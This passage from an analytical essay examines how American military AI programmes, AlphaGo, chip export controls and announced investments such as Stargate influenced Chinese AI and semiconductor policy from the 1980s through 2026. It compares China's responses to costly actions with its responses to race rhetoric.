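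The division of the money supports the same conclusion. Nearly a third went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology, neither of which was an obvious response to lasers in orbit. The programme did have a military side, and its seven fields included space and laser technology. At a planning meeting on 22 March, Zhao discussed Chinese work on space weapons that had already begun, and wanted to use its people and resources to promote high technology more generally. SDI probably helped the four scientists convey urgency, but they also cited other foreign programmes, and Zhao's drive would very likely have led to a similar programme without SDI.

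## American military AI programmes, AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many observers attributed the plan, like the 863 Programme 31 years earlier, to a single foreign shock, in this case AlphaGo, a computer program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese strategists had also been following the Pentagon's plans for military AI and a set of White House reports. These developments influenced Chinese policy almost entirely through what China learned from them, since none cut it off from anything it was buying, as American chip controls would from 2022.

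### What the United States had shown by 2017

The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy began as a speech by Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, at the Reagan Defense Forum in late 2014. He presented it as a way to preserve America's military lead through new technology. The name refers to two Cold War efforts to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided ones. Spending plans followed in the Pentagon's budget request of February 2016, which included about $18 billion over five years for Third Offset technologies, only part of it for AI. This began to make the strategy a costly signal, although Congress still had to provide the funds.

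AlphaGo was evidence of what an American company could do, but not of what the US government intended. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, built it without any government's purposes in mind. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. These wins were credible evidence of capability because a public match against a champion is very hard to fake.

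In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a research strategy, and that December it published a third report, on automation and the economy. The reports set out priorities for federal agencies, but a White House report cannot appropriate money, so by the usual test they were talk rather than costly action. But they were written mainly for the American government, so they were harder to dismiss as bluster than a speech about beating China would have been.

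### What Chinese military writers noticed

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. The first article, from 1988, described American software for supporting military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few others appeared until 2015, when the number began to rise quickly. Ninety of the 140 mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

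Chinese writers paid attention to American plans as well as American machines. One typical passage mentions the Third Offset, the White House research strategy, a Pentagon roadmap for unmanned systems, the drone swarm concept, and projects such as autonomous aerial refuelling. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers had laid out research plans and released the Third Offset to widen the gap with potential opponents. Many Chinese strategists took the White House reports as a sign that the United States was making AI a national strategy. Documents with no new money behind them therefore influenced Chinese assessments more than a strict version of costly-signal theory would predict.

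AlphaGo made at least as strong an impression. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how the program worked and how the military might use the technique. Its co-author Hu Xiaofeng, of the National Defence University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote elsewhere that a military that lags in mechanisation or information technology can catch up over time, but that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

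*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report on Chinese military AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol prompted high-level PLA seminars. Chinese strategists compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. They reasoned that if a program could outplay a champion at Go, AI might one day help to plan operations or even make decisions faster than an enemy could.

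PLA thinking about AI helps separate the influence of AlphaGo from that of the Third Offset. According to Kania, the PLA's intended uses of AI matched known American priorities reasonably closely, and its writers had borrowed the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who only supervises. These similarities suggest that the PLA was watching the Pentagon closely. But the PLA also put unusual weight on war-gaming and on support for commanders' decisions, where the lesson of a strategy game would apply. Even there, AlphaGo was not the only influence, because Chinese writers had also studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research project of the 2000s that tried to predict how a battle might unfold.

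This literature has limits as evidence because it consists of open publications, which do not give the PLA's official position, and because a search for articles about intelligent warfare will mostly find articles by people who believe in it. Two dissenters among the 140, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Kania also expected that PLA services might invoke AI to compete for resources, much as Soviet design bureaus had invoked SDI.

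### Testing the "Sputnik moment"

The Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957 shocked the United States into expanding its space and science programmes. Soon after China released its plan, The New York Times compared AlphaGo's effect on China to Sputnik's effect on the United States. Its evidence came from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They said that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on politicians in China, and AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* reprinted their claim. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularised the same idea, writing in an essay for the Asia Society that people in Beijing's technology district saw AlphaGo's victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration".

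The two professors were in a position to know, but the newspaper did not name them. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* gives a more modest version of their claim, that the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Lee was running a venture capital fund in the district he described, and a story of national awakening suited his business. Still, the match was clearly a major public event. Jeffrey Ding, who was then studying Chinese AI at Oxford and often criticised American exaggerations about it, called the match a "watershed moment" in an interview that Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* reposted.

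The timeline below, whose Chinese entries come mainly from Kania, shows how much planning was already under way.

| Date | American or Google event | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Hagel introduces the Third Offset | |
| May 2015 | | Made in China 2025 covers robotics, intelligent manufacturing and autonomous vehicles |
| July 2015 | | "Internet Plus" policy includes AI among its fields |
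| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | |
| May 2016 | | Three-year plan for AI under Internet Plus |
| August 2016 | | Five-year science plan includes projects on big data and robotics; the science ministry later adds "AI 2.0" |
| October 2016 | First two White House AI reports | |
| March 2017 | | National deep learning laboratory opens under the company Baidu |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | |
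| July 2017 | | New Generation AI Development Plan |

The match against Ke Jie came too late to have shaped much of the plan, because officials completed the text about six weeks later, on 8 July. Lee Sedol's defeat came sixteen months before the plan, which is a plausible interval for drafting one. But AI was already in the State Council's Internet Plus policy, issued eight months before Lee's defeat. The summary in China Law & Practice's *State Council, Guiding Opinions for Actively Enhancing "Internet+" Actions* (2015) lists AI last, in a list that starts with entrepreneurship and includes farming, energy and logistics. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* describes AI as "just the 11th sub-item". By 2015, Baidu's chief executive was also lobbying for a national "China Brain" project.

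It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo influenced the three-year AI plan of May 2016. According to the plan's opening sentence, in CSET's *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, the authorities wrote it to implement the Internet Plus policy, which would make it a product of the earlier agenda. However, an article that spring in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* reported, just after describing the excitement over AlphaGo, that the planning commission and other departments were pressing ahead with the draft. The match may have sped up the plan without being the reason for it.

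*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) is a better guide to the origins of the 2017 plan. Pan Yunhe, a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, became head of the plan's 27-member advisory committee in November 2017. The committee's members are listed in CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. In the article, Pan argued that AI was entering a new stage and that China should plan for it as soon as possible. He cited AlphaGo as one notable breakthrough among several, alongside American companies' acquisitions and IBM's medical software. He gave more weight to the spread of sensors and data, and to demand from Chinese industry and from cities, more than 330 of which were building "intelligent city" projects.

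Pan recommended work on five technologies: AI based on big data, crowd intelligence (which links many people and machines over the internet), "cross-media" systems that combine text, images and sound, human-machine hybrids, and autonomous systems. The plan's opening description of where AI was heading lists all five. Such a specific overlap suggests that much of the technical programme came from Chinese engineers with their own research agenda.

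The plan's stated purpose is broader than the Sputnik story. Its opening assessment, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), does not mention AlphaGo or the United States, but it describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and refers to major developed countries that were issuing plans and strategies for it. This is consistent with Chinese strategists' interest in the White House reports, and *The US Factor* cites analysts who found that the Chinese plan resembled its American counterpart in both its goals and its details. But the assessment gives equal space to slowing growth, an ageing population and environmental limits. Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan in Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) as a major step in carrying out an existing strategy of development through innovation.

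The clearest change in Chinese policy after the Lee Sedol match was its greater ambition. AI was one field among eleven in 2015, but by 2017 it had its own national plan, with a 2030 deadline and a section on military use. AlphaGo and the White House reports very probably contributed to that change, since both impressed people who advised the government or wrote for the PLA, but they did not create the programme. Neither was race rhetoric, because the Go match was not a statement about rivalry and the White House wrote its reports largely for American agencies.

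### How Washington read the plan

Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), published the week the plan came out, reported that China had declared it would catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020. The plan's corresponding target is for Chinese AI to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by then. The paraphrase was reasonable because the United States was the obvious benchmark, but the headline writer added "war". The South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* noted that the plan had itself been labelled a new Sputnik moment, this time for Washington.

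The plan set targets for the size of China's core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030. These figures were not a budget, and private companies would have to build most of the industry. As a signal, the plan therefore resembled an announced programme rather than a completed one. But there was already evidence of China's ability in AI. Kania reported that Chinese researchers had published more papers on deep learning than Americans since 2014, and that Chinese teams had dominated the leading image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017.

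Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the release of China's 2017 AI plan. Technology executives soon appealed to those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later dismissed the claim as rhetoric, concluding that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

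In its first years, the plan was less closely linked to American policy than the press coverage suggests. The Pentagon had already set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in April 2017, three months before the plan was published. In 2018 it created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Congress established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI referred to "strategic competitors" without naming China, while a Pentagon strategy published the next day named China and Russia as making significant military investments in AI.

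In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its members took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade, and recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's annual request for AI then grew from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. A published Chinese target thus became part of the case for American spending. But the commission cited it together with China's resources and actual progress, so it is unclear from the report how the members would have reacted to the target alone.

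Ding objected that American readers had confused ambition with ability. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) built a rough index of national AI potential from hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 points to America's 33 and was ahead only in access to data. China looked stronger by other counts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* reported some 900 Chinese patents related to facial recognition in 2017, against fewer than 150 American ones, but Ding thought such figures gave an incomplete picture. Ding's later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argued that the debate focused too much on inventions and too little on how widely an economy uses them, where China was weak.

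This was a useful correction to claims that China had already won, but an index of capabilities in 2018 could not show whether China would reach a goal set for 2030. By 2025 Williams was describing China as a peer competitor in AI in *Winning the Defining Contest*. Analysts also disagreed about what the Chinese military wanted. The articles in *The US Factor* were mostly about narrowing America's lead, whereas Kania concluded that the PLA meant to overtake the United States. The plan's timetable fits both readings, since it called for matching advanced countries by 2020 and leading the world by 2030.

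### Putin's sentence

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after the Chinese plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". This was clear race rhetoric, although Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. The remark committed Russia to no spending or programme, and the country did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019.

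Western writers quoted the sentence constantly, often in arguments about another country. The preface to Kania's report, for example, uses it to introduce a study of China. American officials sometimes mentioned Russian AI when they announced policies, as in the Pentagon's 2019 strategy. In 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, presented a new AI partnership with allied militaries as a way to counter both China's "21st-century surveillance state" and Russian command systems that relied on AI. In each case the officials cited Russian investments or military systems. Russia does not seem to have been the main reason for any major American AI programme of those years, and Putin's sentence prompted nothing like the commission's response to China.

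China and Russia differed in more than their AI industries. China had a much larger economy, and American strategists already regarded it as the main long-term rival. But this also supports the view that governments take a rival's ambitions more seriously when it has the means to achieve them. If a leader's claim about ruling the world were enough to start a race, Putin's should have started one.

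### Replicator and later military programmes

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones and vessels within 18 to 24 months. She said it was meant to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for it over two fiscal years. Replicator was therefore a public message to Beijing backed by modest spending, and how much it showed about American capability depended on deliveries, which reached hundreds rather than thousands by the deadline. The Pentagon later made larger commitments to other kinds of military AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in January 2026 it issued a new strategy to speed up its use of AI.

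Chinese procurement shows strong demand for military AI in the same period. Shimabukuro (2026), in an AI-assisted summary of a report published that February, describes PLA organisations seeking software to support commanders, combine data from many sensors, recognise targets and see through camouflage. Some of the requests involved generative AI, and together they covered land, sea, air, space and cyber operations. Purchase requests are better evidence of priorities than journal articles, because organisations issue them when they are preparing to spend money.

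They are weak evidence of a response to Replicator. China was interested in decision support as early as 1988, and that interest became prominent after AlphaGo. Its interest in drone swarms, the part of Chinese military AI closest to Replicator, also predates Hicks's announcement of the programme in August 2023. In 2017 Kania was already describing PLA interest in using swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. More convincing evidence would be a Chinese programme or budget increase that began after the announcement and addressed the threat of thousands of cheap American drones, such as an order for defences against them. Even that would be ambiguous, because every army was learning about the threat of cheap drones from the war in Ukraine.

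## American chip controls and China's responses, 2022–2026

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a harder approach to technology competition, saying in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that cut Chinese buyers off from the most powerful AI chips and from equipment for making them. The speech and the rule came from the same government and had much the same aim, so China's reactions to them allow an unusually direct comparison between the effects of words and action.

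### Three weeks between speech and rule

In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) spoke mostly about American investment, including $52 billion for the chip industry, and only briefly about export controls. He said that Washington's previous "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, no longer suited the strategic environment. He added that recent controls on Russia had shown that such measures could harm adversaries as well as prevent them from acquiring technology. *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, an early commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found some of the speech familiar and some of it new.

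BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced a rule covering both the chips China bought and the chips it might make. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. The rule required sellers to get a licence to send China advanced AI chips or parts for supercomputers, and in many cases this applied to chips that foreign companies had made with American technology.

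Chinese factories needed licensed American equipment if they made any of these products:

- logic chips (processors) of an advanced transistor design at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, where a smaller number means a newer manufacturing process
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- flash storage chips with 128 layers or more

BIS would by default deny licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and would decide case by case on those for factories owned by multinationals. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to support production at these factories. The equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on American citizens and residents after five days, and the chip controls after two weeks.

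BIS said that China used these technologies for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. One of its officials, Thea Rozman Kendler, also cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, the target in the State Council's 2017 plan. The official case for the control therefore rested partly on a published Chinese ambition, again alongside evidence of what China was spending and building.

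The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022* (2022). She predicted that the policy would backfire but did not threaten retaliation. The commerce ministry also protested on 10 October, according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (2022). China's first formal step was a complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December, 66 days after the rule.

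China reacted much less to the speech. Lamb (2022) discussed it in an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN on 24 November, ten weeks after Sullivan gave it and seven weeks after the rule. China is not known to have taken any trade measure in response. In September 2022, at about the time of the speech, the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies told them to replace foreign software by 2027, in an order that The Wall Street Journal later described as "Document 79". The order was probably not a response to the speech, because it dealt with software rather than chips, and a five-year plan for the country's largest companies would have been hard to draft within days.

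This comparison gives only moderate support to the view that governments respond to action. The rule came three weeks after the speech, which is too soon for most policy responses, so any slow reaction to the speech would have looked like a reaction to the rule. Beijing had also had an earlier warning in August, when BIS told Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, to stop selling its two best chips to China without a licence. And Sullivan's speech was a better guide to policy than most race rhetoric, because he was describing what the administration was about to do. A Chinese official who dismissed it as empty talk would have lost three weeks in which companies could have stockpiled chips.

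### From complaint to embargo

Over the next three years China moved from legal complaints to withholding materials that American industry needed. The table pairs China's main measures with the foreign action that most plausibly triggered each.

| American or allied measure | China's answer | Delay | Reason China gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, 7 October 2022 | WTO complaint, 12 December 2022 | 66 days | The controls broke trade rules |
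| Chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Review of the memory maker Micron, 31 March 2023; purchase restrictions, 21 May | 175 and 226 days | Network security risks |
| Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment, 30 June 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July 2023 | 3 days | National security and interests |
| Updated chip rule, 17 October 2023 | Wider export licensing of graphite, 20 October 2023 | 3 days | National security and interests |
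| Further chip and equipment rule, 2 December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, 3 December 2024 | 1 day | National security and non-proliferation |
| Global tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths, 4 April 2025 | 2 days | National security and non-proliferation |
| Rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, 30 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | 9 days | Preventing military use abroad |

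China gave up little by filing the WTO complaint, and the complaint was unlikely to achieve much. The WTO's appeals body had stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, so a US appeal against any ruling would leave the case unresolved.

The action against Micron was the first to reduce an American company's sales. China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products, without publishing any technical evidence of the risks it cited. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get memory chips from South Korean and domestic suppliers. The regulator opened its review of Micron on the day Japan, under American pressure, announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It may have been reacting more to controls spreading to American allies than to the original American rule.

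Washington's language had softened by then. In April 2023 Sullivan described the controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning they were strict but covered few technologies, and denied that they amounted to a technology blockade. In the following three months China restricted purchases from Micron and began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, radar and infrared equipment. At the time, China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium. Sullivan's reassurance had no visible effect while the Netherlands and Japan were introducing their own controls, much as Reagan's assurances about SDI had not calmed Soviet leaders.

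The December 2024 measure was the first mineral ban aimed specifically at the United States. One clause prohibited exporting dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. A second banned four groups of materials "in principle" and required stricter checks on graphite. Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a republished Voice of America story, says observers widely saw the announcement as retaliation for Biden's expanded chip restrictions. The announcement came one day after those restrictions, so Beijing must have prepared it in advance.

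The rare-earth controls of October 2025 were broader still. They added elements to the list and covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares the coverage of foreign products to the way American controls had long treated chips. The text of the controls also points to the chip dispute, since it required case-by-case approval when the buyer was making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, one of the thresholds in the American rule of 2022.

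Chinese officials could hardly have written such a system of rare-earth controls in the nine days after the American affiliates rule, most of which were a public holiday in China. That rule extended existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and it probably influenced the timing of China's controls more than their content. The clearest evidence that both governments saw the two measures as counterparts is that they suspended them in parallel. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, each side suspended its own measure for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027, with effect from 9 November 2026. China extended its rare-earth suspension to the same date on the same day, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension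 of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported.

China also restricted rare-earth processing technology in December 2023 and antimony in August 2024, without an equally obvious trigger. It imposed the April 2025 licences in response to tariffs, so Beijing did not reserve its mineral controls for disputes over chips. Apart from the WTO complaint, its stated reasons usually cited security in general terms and so help little in explaining the measures. The timing is more informative, because China had laws and draft measures ready by mid-2023 and tended to use them within days of a new foreign restriction.

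### The remote-access rule of November 2026

American policy tightened at some points and loosened at others. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system that was never enforced. It also restricted and then allowed sales of some Nvidia chips, including the H20 and H200. The controls still had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*).

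On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before supplying these chips to any overseas data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS decides these applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

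The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can also still rent capacity inside the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives 19 November as the date the rule took effect. Data centres already serving Chinese customers then had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

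BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said it "sends a message to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and would protect America's lead in "the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The costly action and the race rhetoric about it reached Chinese officials on the same day.

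China's first response resembled its response in 2022. On 17 November a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further than it had four years earlier. It promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

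Beijing could have carried out the threat by letting its suspension of the December 2024 mineral ban end on 27 November, as scheduled. Stan also describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, under which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. By that account, Washington had just broken the bargain. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Trump and Xi held a warm meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that left the chip dispute unresolved. On 24 November, eight days after the rule, China instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027.

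Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quoted a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who saw the extension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. A week before the American rule, China had also extended its rare-earth suspension by about two months, so the rule does not seem to have changed how Beijing handled the truce. No countermeasure against the rule was publicly known by early December.

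That does not show that China was indifferent. The threat was conditional, and Beijing may be waiting to see how many licences Washington grants after the 90 days. A two-month extension keeps the ban available as a bargaining tool in talks on the truce, which expires on 10 January. China can also retaliate without announcing it. American officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and licensing officials can easily delay them further.

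China retaliated openly on 5 August 2026 despite the truce. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that Beijing tightened export controls on drones bound for the United States, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and banned six American organisations from doing business in China for their role in sanctions over Xinjiang. Beijing also suspended some factory inspections by American certification agencies.

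The commerce ministry said it was responding to restrictions that the US Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly imposed since the Busan meeting, on areas such as drones, routers, testing laboratories and submarine cables. Some of China's measures closely matched these, covering drones in response to the drone restrictions and certification in response to those on testing laboratories. The ministry called its measures "overall restrained" and warned of more if Washington introduced further restrictions.

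Washington did so in November, on a matter that was arguably more important to China, and Beijing had still taken no visible action nearly three weeks later. One possible reason is that China's August measures were a response to months of accumulated restrictions, so a reaction to the chip rule may not have had time to develop. Another is that stopping mineral exports would have endangered the whole truce, whereas limits on drones and printers did not. In either case, an American official who took China's August warning literally would have expected a faster response, so Chinese threats need to be discounted as much as American speeches do.

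### Replacing what the controls took away

Retaliation is meant to hurt the other side, and a government can suspend it when relations improve. But China has continued adapting through every truce to make the controls matter less.

Companies adapted fastest. The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, keeping most of the computing power but slowing the data exchange. BIS ended these sales with the update it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

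Chinese developers also learned to use their limited chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s and wrote software to work around the slow connections between chips. Many Chinese laboratories adopted designs that save computing power by running only a small part of a model for each word it processes. American laboratories used similar designs, so the chip shortage cannot have been the only reason for adopting them.

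Many Chinese companies also release their models for anyone to download. Customers can then run the models on their own hardware, which helps developers that are short of chips. But open release is also a common way for newcomers to attract users, and companies with plenty of computing power have done it too.

Renting chips abroad was the most direct replacement for importing them. Stan cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that put rented chips at nearly a third of China's advanced computing power. If the forecast was right, the remote-access rule could do considerable material damage, whatever Chinese officials conclude from it about American intentions.

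Domestic manufacturing has been slower. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, although the American rule was meant to hold Chinese factories above 14 nanometres. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and SMIC used older ones, which need more steps to produce such fine detail. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

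Chinese chipmakers responded by buying as much of the older equipment as they could, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Part of the rise came from ASML filling old orders, but companies had good reason to buy before the Dutch controls took full effect. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a state-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips.

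The largest sum came from the government. In May 2024, nearly 20 months after the rule, China registered the third phase of its national chip investment fund with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined.

### How much was already planned?

China wanted its own chip industry long before the American controls of 2022. It set up the first phase of its chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, when it was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of getting 70% of core components and materials from domestic suppliers within a decade. In 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger.

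American actions then made the danger of depending on foreign technology concrete. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and survived because Trump agreed to lift the ban. Over the following months Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a series on 35 technologies that China relied on foreigners for, starting with lithography machines. In 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for the company with American equipment.

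Much of China's apparent response to the October 2022 rule began before it. SMIC was already shipping a 7-nanometre chip for cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Reuters described the Shenzhen lithography machine as the product of a six-year effort, which would put the start of that effort around 2019.

The growth of China's chip fund suggests that the 2022 rule enlarged an existing programme and did not create it. The fund's second phase, in 2019, raised about 204 billion yuan, 47% more than the first. With the same percentage increase, the third phase would have raised about 300 billion yuan. It raised 344 billion, so on this assumption only about 44 billion yuan, or 13% of the total, was additional. The estimate is rough because two earlier phases are a weak basis for a trend, and the second phase was itself partly a response to the ZTE and Huawei cases.

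This objection weakens the claim that the October rule transformed Chinese policy, but it does little to show that race rhetoric did. The earlier American influences on the programme were also actions, and the programme began in 2014 and 2015 for largely domestic reasons.

### Shortages and suspicion

The rule could have changed Chinese behaviour by depriving companies of chips or by changing what officials believed about the United States. In public, Chinese officials described it as evidence of hostile intent. China Daily reported officials and experts calling it part of a systematic push to contain China's technological rise. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He rarely named the United States so directly, but he was speaking of the whole relationship, including tariffs, Taiwan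 and chips.

Officials who had watched what happened to ZTE and Huawei may have learned little from the rule. If an official in 2022 already put the probability of serious American technology denial at 0.9, a costly act as informative as the export ban in the earlier example would have raised it only to about 0.99. The rule would have affected such an official mainly through the shortage it caused.

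The 2022 rule gave China new information about the scope of American controls, because it applied to every Chinese company that wanted the best chips, whatever that company had done. Washington could present its earlier case against ZTE as a punishment for breaking the law and its case against Huawei as a worry about one company's networks. BIS described the 2022 rule as "targeted", but Sullivan had said in his speech that the aim was the largest possible lead. Chinese officials had reason to believe Sullivan's broader version, because governments rarely gain from exaggerating the reach of their restrictions to the country they restrict. The speech may therefore have mattered more after the rule than before it, as a guide to how far the controls would go.

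Chinese companies mostly behaved as though they were short of chips. They bought weakened Nvidia chips while they could, rented others abroad and used computing power sparingly. The government's behaviour fits suspicion of the United States better. It paid for domestic versions of equipment and software that China could still buy abroad, and ordered state companies to stop using foreign software that no American rule had banned. When Washington again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it.

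## Stargate, the Genesis Mission and announced investment

Unlike chip controls, the large data centres that American companies announced from January 2025 took nothing away from Chinese buyers, because Washington already barred them from buying the best chips in them. As with AlphaGo, any Chinese reaction would have depended on what officials learned about American ability and plans. Announced investment is hard to use as evidence of either, because it becomes a sunk cost only as companies sign contracts, put up buildings and install chips.

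### Who was to pay for Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump presented the Stargate Project at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. According to Fortune (2025), Son said the investment would start with $100 billion and aim for $500 billion over four years. The companies' statement, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), said only that the project "intends to invest" the $500 billion, but promised to begin deploying $100 billion immediately. It also said the project would "secure American leadership in AI", so the statement combined race rhetoric with an investment plan.

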